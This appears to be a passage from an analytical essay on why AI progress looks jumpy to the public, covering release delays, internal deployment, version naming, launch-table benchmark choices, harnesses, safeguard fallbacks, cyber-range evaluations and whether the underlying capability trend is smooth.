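One objection is that releasing a model may speed up the whole field. Before the launch, OpenAI asked forecasters with strong track records how its choices might affect competition between developers. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce "acceleration risk", OpenAI's term for the risk of a race that lowers safety standards and speeds up AI development. If so, the release schedule changes b, which is fixed in the formula. Releasing models sooner would let people practice with each one earlier but give them less time before the next.

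Gradual public release also leaves a company free to use its best models internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of public release, because companies can use these models to speed up the research that produces later ones. By the time outsiders can examine a model, the company may already have used it to help build its successor. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) says it is unclear whether companies assess internal systems as thoroughly as public ones. Internal use is a strong objection to gradual release if the main worry is AI that accelerates AI research, but it matters less for schools or most employers, who are affected mainly by publicly released models.

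When a release is restricted, different groups see different jumps in progress. At the current pace, partners who receive models two months before everyone else stay 2.3 points ahead. Anthropic's cybersecurity partners, for instance, had Mythos Preview nine weeks before the public got Fable 5. The public's gains can also vary by subject. When Fable 5 detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, it usually passes the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5's launch therefore brought a large improvement in everyday programming and almost none in the restricted subjects, which a single index score cannot show.

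When a developer skips releasing some of its models, the gains between its public releases get larger. A company that finishes a model every three months but releases only every second one doubles the gain between releases, from 3.5 points to 7. A company could also sell only weaker versions of its models. One participant in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to keep their largest models private and use them to train cheaper ones for customers. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and 20% expected public release. The sample is small, but if that half is right, the jumps the public sees will increasingly depend on what companies choose to sell.

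### How long developers hold models now

Recent delays seem shorter than GPT-4's. Buck believes that companies now release models fairly soon after training and testing them, because waiting would put them at a competitive disadvantage. In the same post, Buck guesses that an employee's inside information is about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. That estimate includes secrets about safety methods and training as well as unreleased models.

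Buck's example of a long delay is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. Q*, the earlier project behind it, is known to have existed ten months before that, in November 2023. The delay between finishing o1 and releasing it was probably shorter, since a project starts before its model is finished.

A model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date when its training data end, gives a rough upper limit on the delay, because a developer cannot finish training a model before its data exist. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a cutoff of June 2026, and Anthropic released the model on 1 September, so the delay was at most three months. For GPT-4, the limit is about 18 months, because most of its data ended in September 2021. GPT-4's true delay was far shorter, so much of the fall from 18 months to three may come from more recent training data.

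Direct evidence of internal use is less complete. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that Anthropic appears to have used Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 internally before releasing them, and that OpenAI appears to have done the same with GPT-5.5, but it does not say for how long.

If the typical delay did fall from seven months to two after GPT-4, the public frontier made a one-time gain of five months' progress. At 14 points a year, this is 5.8 points, about a sixth of the rise from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. At the slower pace of 2023, it would be 2.5 points.

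Delays could also lengthen again. *Model access for third-parties*, a post from mid-2026, predicts that public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months, because governments will become more involved in release decisions and stronger models will need more checks. Buck adds that a company with a secure lead would feel less pressure to release its best work, especially if its own AI were speeding up its research.

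Longer delays could hide a real acceleration. Suppose the pace of progress doubles to 28 points a year, while the release delay grows from two months to five between two releases six months apart. The second model was finished only three months after the first, so the public sees a gain of 7 points, the same as if neither the pace nor the delay had changed.

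## How version numbers set the point of comparison

A developer chooses its models' version numbers, and nobody outside the company checks that a new number stands for a particular amount of progress. But people use the number to decide what to compare a model with. They tend to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4, although OpenAI released more than a dozen other models in between.

The improvement a person sees in a release is

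apparent gain = C(new model) − C(comparison model)

where C is capability, as before. If capability rises at a steady rate, the apparent gain depends only on how old the comparison model is. Picking an older one enlarges the gain in the same way as a longer release gap. Two people can therefore agree on every score and still disagree about whether a release was a big advance.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

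OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The table uses the September 2026 scores from Epoch AI to compare it with eight earlier models.

| Comparison model | Released | ECI | GPT-5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.19 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.80 | 21.2 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.67 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.63 | 12.4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.06 | 2.9 |
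| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 143.02 | 7.0 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.51 | 2.5 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 146.91 | 3.1 |

GPT-5 was 23.8 points better than GPT-4 but only 2.5 points better than o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. OpenAI had already released about nine tenths of the improvement since GPT-4 in models with other names. GPT-4o and the models between it and GPT-4 added 2.6 points, the o1 models added 13.9, and o3 and o3-pro added 4.8.

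Nobody could have worked this out from the names. GPT-4.5 sounds like the model just before GPT-5, yet it scored five points below o1, which had come out two months earlier. GPT-4.1 came out after GPT-4.5. The name "o3" doesn't indicate where the model belongs in the GPT series.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced the model it later released as o3, with large gains on difficult tests of mathematics, programming and science. The journalist Garrison Lovely argues in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* that OpenAI could have called that model GPT-5, and that it would probably have seemed more worthy of the name. Without any change to the models or their release dates, "GPT-5" would then have arrived in April 2025 with a lead of 20.9 points over GPT-4 on Epoch's scores, and the August model would have been a modest update to it.

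Epoch's trend line was at 150.07 on the day GPT-5 came out, and GPT-5 scores 150.00. That is almost exactly what a steady trend would predict, so neither the 23.8-point gain nor the 2.5-point gain is evidence that progress had sped up or slowed down.

### How commentators judged the launch

Several commentators were disappointed. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), published in Puck on launch day, noted that many people had expected GPT-5 a year earlier. It listed GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 as incremental releases that apparently didn't merit the name GPT-5, and described an industry-wide shift from giant leaps to smaller gains. By the index, most of the improvement people were still waiting for had already come from those releases.

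In *GPT-5*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford called the model's release "a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people". He compared the model mainly with its current rivals. It did not beat Grok 4 on the ARC-AGI puzzles, and its lead on a test of research skills was within the margin of error. On FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, its improvement was about in line with the trend.

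The second half of that verdict fits anyone who had stayed with GPT-4o. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, from the newsletter The Batch, reports that OpenAI made GPT-5 the only option in ChatGPT without warning. For a GPT-4o user, this was a change of about 21 points on the index. Everyday answers probably improved less, because GPT-5 was a group of models, and a router sent some requests to a quick model and others to a slower one that reasons first. Epoch has no separate score for the quick model, but in the later GPT-5.5 generation, the quick version, GPT-5.5 Instant, scores 143.6, while GPT-5.5 scores 158.7.

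According to the Batch article, GPT-5 beat OpenAI's earlier models on most of the reported benchmarks but beat competitors' models on only some of them.

Lovely thought the critics had chosen the wrong comparison. People remembered GPT-4 as an enormous advance because they had compared it with much older technology, but they compared GPT-5 with models only a few months old. Lovely argued that GPT-5 was a massive step up from GPT-4.

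This explanation doesn't cover every critic. Alex Wilkins, whose New Scientist article said GPT-5's "modest gains" suggested a slowdown, did compare it with GPT-4. Wilkins told Obsolete that scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had risen from 44% with GPT-3 to 86% with GPT-4, but by only a few more points with GPT-5. Wilkins found a slowdown because of the choice of test, since GPT-4's score left room for a rise of at most 14 points.

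The time horizon has no such ceiling. Epoch AI found that GPT-4's was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. Lovely read similar figures as a relative slowdown, but noted that the gap between releases was five months shorter for GPT-5. Adjusted for that difference, growth was slightly faster between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A 36-fold increase in 34 months is a doubling every 6.6 months, while a 25-fold increase in 29 months is a doubling every 6.2 months.

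Some of the disappointment had little to do with capability. The router failed at launch, and OpenAI had to restore the older models for paying users after complaints. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Platformer that the company had "definitely screwed some things up in the rollout". Altman had also raised expectations by saying how frightening the new model was.

Two days after GPT-5's release, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Lovely notes that Trump decided shortly afterwards to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China. Sacks's comment shows that people were drawing conclusions about the pace of AI from one launch, though the timing doesn't prove that GPT-5's reception influenced the chip decision.

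### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol

Over the next eleven months, OpenAI improved its models a great deal without changing the first digit of the version number. GPT-5.6 Sol, which became generally available on 9 July 2026, scores 161.06. Its lead over GPT-5 is 11.1 points, more than four times GPT-5's lead over o3-pro.

The gain came over five releases. GPT-5.1 scored slightly below GPT-5, then GPT-5.2 added 3.7 points, GPT-5.4 added 3.2, GPT-5.5 added 2.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol added 2.4. (The only GPT-5.3 in Epoch's table is a coding model, GPT-5.3 Codex.) Three of these gains were about as large as GPT-5's gain over o3-pro, or larger, although each update changed only the digit after the decimal point.

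OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) calls Sol "a next-generation model" in its full title and describes a "step change in capabilities". The version number made the release sound smaller than that. The software engineer Addy Osmani, in *Notes on GPT-5.6 "Sol"*, praised the decision to avoid "6.0" as "honest expectation-setting", because people would lose trust in a 6.0 that behaved like the last generation. On the index, Sol was an ordinary step and scored slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro, the best model OpenAI already sold.

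The same post introduced a formal naming system in which the number marks a model's generation and the names Sol, Terra and Luna mark three levels of capability and price. OpenAI said that Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the cost, and their index scores are indeed close, at 158.9 and 158.7. Luna scores 156.2. The spread between the three GPT-5.6 models is about twice the gain from GPT-5.5 to Sol, so the tier matters more than the change of generation. The spread was even wider for GPT-5, whose smallest version, GPT-5 nano, scored nearly nine points below the main model and also below the older o1.

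GPT-6 Astra came out eight weeks after Sol. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer through its screen, compared with 65.7% for Sol (InfoQ, 2026). Lee listed Astra at 166 on the ECI. Someone who tried GPT-5 and then waited for GPT-6 would have seen a 16-point jump on that index, though about three quarters of the gain was already present in the 5.x models.

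### Claude Fable 5 and its predecessors

Claude Fable 5 had at least three possible predecessors when Anthropic released it in June 2026. A Claude customer got a gain of 4.8 points over Claude Opus 4.8, the company's previous best public model. The public frontier rose by only 0.8 points, because GPT-5.5 Pro, the previous best from any company, already scored higher than Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's selected partners already had a third predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 exceeded every model it had "ever made generally available" excludes Mythos Preview. For these partners, the release was a small update. In the same announcement, Anthropic told them to expect Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, to be "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" Mythos Preview, and thezvi reached much the same conclusion after going through the benchmark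 results.

A user's impression can also differ from the index. AGI Friday's *The Fabled Fable 5* calls the model a noticeable step up and says that GPT-5.5 "feels like a buffoon in comparison". Fable 5 scored 3.8 points above the standard GPT-5.5 but only 0.8 above the Pro version. The newsletter still judged Fable 5 to be only a bit above trend, which matches Epoch's data, where it was half a point above the trend line.

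Andrej Karpathy, by then an Anthropic employee, compared the arrival of Fable 5 to a major version change. On 19 May, three weeks before the launch, Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reported that he was starting that week on the team that pretrains Claude.

His comparison shows that the step felt large, but not how large it was, because Anthropic's major version changes have varied so much. Claude Opus 4 scored only 1.2 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a difference well within the margin of error. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 5.5 points above Opus 4.1. Fable 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was about four times as large as the gain from Opus 4, a major version, and slightly smaller than the gain from Opus 4.5, a minor one.

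### Whether a new major number carries information

One could argue that developers save major version numbers for new training runs or larger models. If so, the number would give some information about how a company built a model, even if it didn't measure the result.

This used to be roughly true. Before GPT-5's release, Altman recalled in an interview covered by The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-5 is "probably coming sometime this summer"* that OpenAI used to train a model and release it, then train and release a new big one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* in November 2024 that when pretraining was most of the work, a company could train a family of models in several sizes, give them related names, and then start on the next generation.

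Recent releases offer some support too. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far. Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* says OpenAI attributed the model to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Anthropic has not disclosed the size of Fable 5, but Willison inferred from its speed, price and knowledge that it is large, and "maybe the largest yet from any vendor".

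But Amodei also explained why the old system no longer worked. Some models take much longer to train than others, so the models in a family no longer finish together. A company can improve its pretraining and produce a better model of the same size. Models also differ in speed and cost, which a single sequence of numbers cannot represent. "No one's figured out naming," Amodei said. He would not promise that there would ever be a Claude 4, because a new type of model might make Anthropic restart its numbering.

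In October 2024, Anthropic released an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name as the June version. Epoch scores the June version at 130.0 and the October version at 134.3. Many users called the new one "3.6" to tell them apart, and Amodei agreed that it should have had a better name.

Altman also acknowledged how much freedom OpenAI had in choosing version numbers. Asked whether people would be able to tell GPT-5 from a very good GPT-4.5, he replied, "Not necessarily." He said OpenAI could keep improving 4.5, or "at some point you could call it five". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI has started a new podcast* reports that he was also considering names such as GPT-5.1 for later updates. OpenAI adopted that scheme in November 2025.

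The largest change in training methods during this period didn't get a major GPT number either. OpenAI introduced its reasoning models under a separate name, o1, and their arrival marks the start of Epoch's faster trend. Someone who waited for a new GPT number to signal a new kind of model would have noticed the change almost a year late.

Even when a new major version number reflects a bigger training run, it is a poor guide to the size of the improvement. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 5, the five decimal updates added 1.4, 5.5, 5.0, 1.0 and 1.8 points. The change from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 added 3.9 points, the third largest of the six gains. GPT-6 Astra's four-point lead over Sol is about twice what steady progress would produce in eight weeks, but Sol was two points below Epoch's trend line, so some of the gain may have been catching up.

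Version numbers are least reliable for comparing models from different tiers. Claude Sonnet 5 came out a month after Claude Opus 4.8 and has a higher number, but it belongs to a cheaper line of models and scores 1.9 points lower. It was an improvement for people who had been using Sonnet 4.6, which it beat by 3.7 points, but an Opus 4.8 user who switched because of the higher number would probably have ended up with a slightly weaker model.

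## How benchmark scores reported at launch enlarge a gain

On the day a model comes out, most people see a table of benchmark percentages that the developer compiled, not an index score. Those percentages can rise quickly or slowly even when ability rises at a constant rate.

### Equal steps in ability, unequal steps in score

The ECI formula converts ability into an expected score along an S-shaped *logistic curve*. Suppose successive models improve in equal steps of 1/α, where α is the benchmark's slope. For ARC-AGI, α is about 0.2, so each step is about five ECI points, or about four months of progress at the recent pace.

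| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |
| Gain in percentage points | – | 15 | 23 | 23 | 15 | 7 | 3 |

The seventh model improves on the sixth by as much as the fourth improves on the third, but the score rises by 3 points instead of 23. Anyone watching only this benchmark would think progress had sped up and then almost stopped.

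When scores are close to 100%, the failure rate is more informative than the success rate. A rise from 88% to 95% cuts the failure rate from 12% to 5%, though it looks small as a change in score.

Developers stop reporting a benchmark once models have nearly solved it. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes how developers moved from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified to a harder one as scores approached the limit. Anthropic plans to drop GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because its models already score about 94%. This is sensible, but developers therefore keep adding new benchmarks to their launch tables at the stage when scores on them rise fastest. Each launch can then show gains of 15 or 20 points even if the pace of progress never changes.

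### Tasks with many steps

Pass-or-fail scoring can make the rise steeper still. If a task has n steps, and a model completes each one with probability p, its chance of completing the whole task is pⁿ. For a task with 20 steps:

| Success rate per step | Success rate for the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.2% |
| 0.85 | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 12.2% |
| 0.95 | 35.8% |
| 0.99 | 81.8% |

As the success rate per step rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the model goes from almost never finishing the task to finishing it more than a third of the time. The first five-point increase, from 0.80 to 0.85, adds less than 3 points to the final score, while the last, from 0.90 to 0.95, adds almost 24.

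The formula assumes that the steps are independent and that one mistake ruins the task. Real agents can notice and fix mistakes, so their scores may not follow this curve exactly. Still, a test that gives no partial credit can show no improvement for a long time while the model gets better at every step.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers have argued about this effect before. Wei and colleagues (2022) used the term *emergent abilities* for abilities that appeared only in larger language models and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from smaller ones. On some arithmetic problems, for example, accuracy stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply.

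Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most sudden jumps in language models' abilities came from how answers were scored. When they gave the GPT-3 family's arithmetic answers partial credit according to how close each was to the correct one, the sharp rise became a smooth improvement. With larger test sets, they also found that the smaller models sometimes got the exact answer, which small test sets had missed.

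"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, occurred under two scoring rules. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other gave credit only if the model ranked the right option first. The researchers also produced apparent emergent abilities on purpose in image-processing networks by choosing a strict scoring rule.

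Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper, replied that people often need an exact answer, since a sum that is nearly right is still wrong. Du and colleagues (2024) raised a different objection. They found that on some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their error at predicting text fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Scoring therefore explains many of the jumps, but possibly not all.

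This dispute was about model scale. The researchers compared small and large models, often from the same family, so their results don't show whether AI progress was smooth from month to month. The narrower lesson for launch tables is that an all-or-nothing score can jump without a jump in the underlying ability.

### Choices in a launch table

A developer's choice of benchmarks can affect how large a gain looks, even when every reported score is accurate. On SWE-Bench Pro, the harder coding test, Claude Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 69.2% to 58.6%. On DeepSWE, another coding test, GPT-5.5 beats Opus 4.8 70% to 58%, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore each advertise a lead of more than ten points. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick results, and tries to limit the effect on its index by running its own tests and collecting scores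 from independent leaderboards.

The size of a model's lead also depends on which rivals it is compared with. The results table in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes GPT-5.5 but not the stronger GPT-5.5 Pro. On BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure information online, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 84.4%, a lead of 3.6 points. *How good is Mythos?*, a blog post from May 2026, gives GPT-5.5 Pro's score as 90.1%, which puts Mythos 5 behind by 2.1 points. Anthropic also reported 93.3% for a team of Mythos 5 agents working together, which would put it ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro.

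Scores also depend on the *harness*, the software that lets a model read files, run commands and use other tools. CAIS tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic on SWE-Bench Pro with the same simple harness, and the ranking reversed.

| Model | Developer's reported score | Score in CAIS's common harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | 56.7% |

A new harness can raise a score without any change to the model. R&D World noted that Opus 4.8's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, rose from 74.6% to 82.7% when Anthropic switched harnesses. That 8.1-point rise is larger than the 5.3 points separating Opus 4.8 from Mythos 5 in the new harness. Anthropic switched because the old harness timed out more often, and it retested Opus 4.8, so the comparison in its own table is fair. But a reader who compared Mythos 5's 88.0% with the older published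 figure would have seen a gain of 13.4 points.

Limits on computing effort can matter even more. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* reports a GPT-5 score of 23.3% in the benchmark's first round of tests and 41.8% on the later leaderboard. Some leaderboard runs had a spending cap and a 50-turn limit, while others had no cap and up to 250 turns. A change in these limits probably explains much of the difference, though the leaderboard's GPT-5 run also used a high reasoning setting.

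Tools can also change the result. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Mythos 5 scored 2.2 points higher than Mythos Preview without tools but 0.2 points lower with them.

Giving a model several attempts at each task usually raises its score, but by less than it would if the attempts were independent. *APEX-SWE* (Kottamasu, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 software engineering tasks, running each task three times. On tasks that involved diagnosing faults in running software, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 31.7% of single attempts. If each attempt had an independent 31.7% chance of success, the model would have solved 68% of the tasks at least once in three tries. It actually solved 39%, because it tended to succeed or fail repeatedly on the same tasks. Comparing its best-of-three score with another model's single-attempt score would still have given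 it more than seven extra points.

### Claude Fable 5's scores and its index gain

At its June 2026 launch, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 58.6% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5 scored 80%. *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026), by Mercor, the company behind that benchmark, reported 65.5% for Fable 5, compared with 45.3% for Opus 4.8. Mercor called this the largest jump it had recorded between consecutive frontier releases.

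On the ECI, Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 by only 3.8 points, or a little over three months of progress, and Opus 4.8 by only 4.8 points, or about four months. Epoch AI's 90% range for Fable 5 overlaps the ranges for both other models.

A gain of 20 percentage points and a gain of four ECI points can describe the same improvement, because the units are different. The last column below shows the score Fable 5 would get, starting from the older model's score, if each benchmark had ARC-AGI's slope of 0.2. The real slopes may differ, so these scores are only a rough guide.

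| Benchmark | Compared with | Older model's score | Fable 5's score | ECI gap | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | 80.0% | 3.8 | 75% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 80.0% | 4.8 | 85% |
| APEX-SWE | Opus 4.8 | 45.3% | 65.5% | 4.8 | 68% |
| APEX-Agents | Opus 4.8 | 42.5% | 45.0% | 4.8 | 66% |

Both headline gains are close to what an ordinary improvement of four or five index points could produce in the middle of a benchmark's range. The APEX-Agents result in the last row is more surprising. On this Mercor test of professional work in law, banking and consulting, Fable 5 gained only 2.5 points and finished behind Gemini 3.5 Flash, a cheaper Google model that scores eight points lower on the ECI. Mercor published both results together but put the 20-point lead in its headline.

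Before Fable 5 came out, Opus 4.8 already led GPT-5.5 by 10.6 points on SWE-Bench Pro, about half of Fable 5's lead, despite scoring slightly lower than GPT-5.5 on the ECI. Anthropic's models seem especially strong at this kind of work. Ho and colleagues found the same pattern on SWE-bench Verified, where earlier Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted. Mythos Preview reached 77.8% on SWE-Bench Pro in April, so Fable 5 beat Anthropic's best existing model by only 2.2 points.

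The test itself is also in doubt. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. According to The Decoder, some have too strict, vague or misleading requirements. If the estimate is right, a model scoring 80% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these may still be solvable, but a model could also pass them by remembering the published solutions. Anthropic screens for memorised answers, and *How good is Mythos?* notes that the company's estimates for Mythos Preview showed more signs of memorisation on SWE-Bench Pro than on the older Verified test.

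The APEX-SWE gain is harder to dismiss. In the months before, scores rose only from 40.5% for Opus 4.6 to 45.3% for Opus 4.8, although the index rose by 2.8 points between those models. All three scores are in the middle of the range, where the curve is steep, so its steepness can't explain why the next 4.8 index points brought a gain four times as large. The margin of error on each score is about six points, too small to explain a 20-point difference.

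Fable 5 also worked differently from Opus 4.8. Mercor found that it ran an average of 10.4 tool calls in parallel per task, while Opus 4.8 ran none, and that it almost never read whole files when it needed only a few lines. Its largest gain, 26 points, was in diagnosing faults in running software. Kottamasu and colleagues had found that earlier models often failed at this because they searched logs badly and worked from incomplete results. Better working methods could therefore have produced a real jump in this skill without an equally large one in general capability.

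### Refusals and fallbacks

Outside testers had trouble working out which model they were measuring. In Anthropic's own apps, Fable 5's safeguards passed flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Developers who used the model directly got a refusal instead, unless they had turned on the same fallback. Anthropic said the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but difficult science and security questions are much more common in benchmarks than in ordinary use.

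Artificial Analysis allowed the fallback to Opus 4.8 and recorded it in about 8% of tasks. Its overall score of 64.9 for Fable 5, about five points ahead of GPT-5.5, therefore includes some of Opus 4.8's work. Vals AI, another testing company, published results both with the fallback and with refusals counted as failures. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in The Batch, reports that the second method lowered Fable 5's overall score only from 75.1% to 74.9%. But on GPQA Diamond, its score fell from 93.2% to 55.6%, and its rank fell from second to 94th.

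The counting rule also affected the comparison with GPT-5.5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Fable 5's safeguards intervened in about 35% of the tasks. On the tasks it completed by itself, Fable 5 passed 22.8%, one point behind GPT-5.5. With the fallback answers included, its score was 22.0% and the gap grew to two points. The ARC Prize Foundation didn't run its verified tests on Fable 5, because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days and the foundation wanted to protect its private questions.

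thezvi argues that fallback answers should count, because they are what a customer gets. That is the right rule for someone deciding whether to pay for Fable 5. For measuring how far Anthropic's research had advanced, it gives too low a figure. On Terminal-Bench, the safeguards interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, and it scored 84.3%, while Mythos 5 scored 88.0% with the same underlying model. The lead over Opus 4.8 was 1.6 points for the public product and 5.3 for the model with fewer safeguards. Fable 5's ECI score has the same weakness to the extent that it draws on tests that triggered the safeguards, so the true capability gap may be larger than 4.8 points.

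### From no completions to three in ten

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on *cyber ranges*, or simulated computer networks. One range has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

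The capability seems to appear suddenly if we count only completed attempts, but average progress rose from 50% to 69% of the range. *How good is Mythos?* adds that Opus 4.6 had already come close to completing it, reaching step 28 in its best attempt.

This might require only a small improvement at each step. Suppose all 32 steps are equally difficult and each attempt ends at the first failure. Raising the success rate per step from 95.3% to 97.6% would raise the average number of completed steps from 16 to 22, and the chance of finishing all 32 from 22% to 46%. Both models finished less often than that, perhaps because the last steps are harder than the first.

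Ten attempts is also a small sample. If both models had been equally likely to finish, Mythos Preview would still have made all three completions about one time in ten. The results also depend on how much computing power the models can use. AISI allowed up to 100 million *tokens*, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and found that Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit.

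A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview, with the same name, had completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, double the earlier version's rate. It also completed a second range, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed the first range in 3 of 10.

Benchmarks can also hide a large gain. *How good is Mythos?* pooled several cybersecurity tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was less than a month ahead of the trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) later combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated a lead of seven months, with a 90% range of three to thirteen. Some tests in earlier comparisons had used a weaker version of the model, and others were already nearly solved, which left little room for higher scores. The larger gain appeared on newer,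 harder tests. A small gain on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model has improved only slightly.

### Why a threshold can still matter

An all-or-nothing score exaggerates the change in ability, but it may describe the change in usefulness quite well. Suppose a job takes a person two hours, and checking an AI's attempt takes half an hour. If the attempt fails, the person still has to do the whole job. Delegating saves time on average only if the AI succeeds in more than 25% of its attempts.

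For a job with 20 steps, the AI starts to save time when its success rate per step passes 93.3%. At 92%, it finishes 19% of jobs and wastes about seven minutes of its user's time per job on average. At 94%, it finishes 29% and saves about five minutes. At 99%, it saves more than an hour. A small, steady improvement can therefore make a tool that used to waste time worth using every day.

When a single success is enough, repeated attempts make the threshold sharper. If a model's chance of success on each independent attempt rises from zero to 30%, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts rises from zero to about 97%. This matters in cybersecurity, where an attacker may be able to try again after a failure. AISI cautions that its ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so its results can't show whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended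 network. But Epoch AI concludes that if capabilities like these became widely available, organisations would probably have to fix software flaws much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

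## Whether the underlying trend is smooth, and on what scale

Release gaps, delays, names and scoring rules can all make steady progress look sudden, but that doesn't prove progress is steady. The usual case for treating a visible jump as a sampling artifact goes like this:

1. AI improves through a large number of small changes.
2. Many small changes add up to a smooth rise.
3. The steps people see therefore come from when and how they look.

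The argument fails if one change is much larger than the rest, or if many small changes take effect together. It also needs a scale, because calling progress steady requires deciding what counts as an equal amount of improvement.

### Why small improvements add up smoothly

Suppose a field makes n independent improvements a year, each worth μ points on average, with a standard deviation of σ. The year's progress averages nμ, with a standard deviation of σ√n. As a share of the total, the variation is

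σ√n / (nμ) = σ / (μ√n)

so it shrinks as the number of improvements grows. The table assumes progress of 14 points a year and improvements of very uneven size (σ equal to μ).

| Improvements per year | Average size | Typical variation in a year's total |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 points | ±7.0 points |
| 25 | 0.56 | ±2.8 |
| 100 | 0.14 | ±1.4 |
| 400 | 0.035 | ±0.7 |

With 100 improvements a year, the yearly gain would be between 12.6 and 15.4 points in most years, but with only four, it could easily be three times as large in one year as in another.

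One reason to expect many small improvements in AI is that engineers work at the same time on chips, training software, data and the hundreds of settings that control a training run. Aircraft, which have thousands of parts, improve gradually for a similar reason. The comparison fits the training process better than the models themselves, which have rather simple and uniform designs. If computing power is the main limit on capability, steady progress in hardware will also lead to steady progress in the models.

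Another explanation for smooth progress is that if thousands of researchers each have a small chance of finding something useful, the number of discoveries per year becomes predictable. The most important discoveries also tend to come early, because more people are looking for them and more routes lead to them, so later ones tend to be smaller. This is probably the strongest argument for smoothness, but it assumes that researchers search efficiently, when they could overlook a simple and powerful idea for decades.

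Progress may also follow the knowledge of the people in the field, which grows at a fairly stable rate. That would explain smooth progress even in fields with bottlenecks, but the explanation is very hard to test.

A smooth record doesn't prove that the advances behind it were small. In *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt attributes most of the gains on ImageNet, a photo-labelling benchmark, to only about ten advances, yet the record improved smoothly. One of these advances was batch normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network in a stable range during training. Removing it would greatly harm later models, yet the paper that introduced it lowered the record error rate only from 4.94% to 4.82%. Greenblatt thinks the researchers probably stopped improving their system once they had beaten the record.

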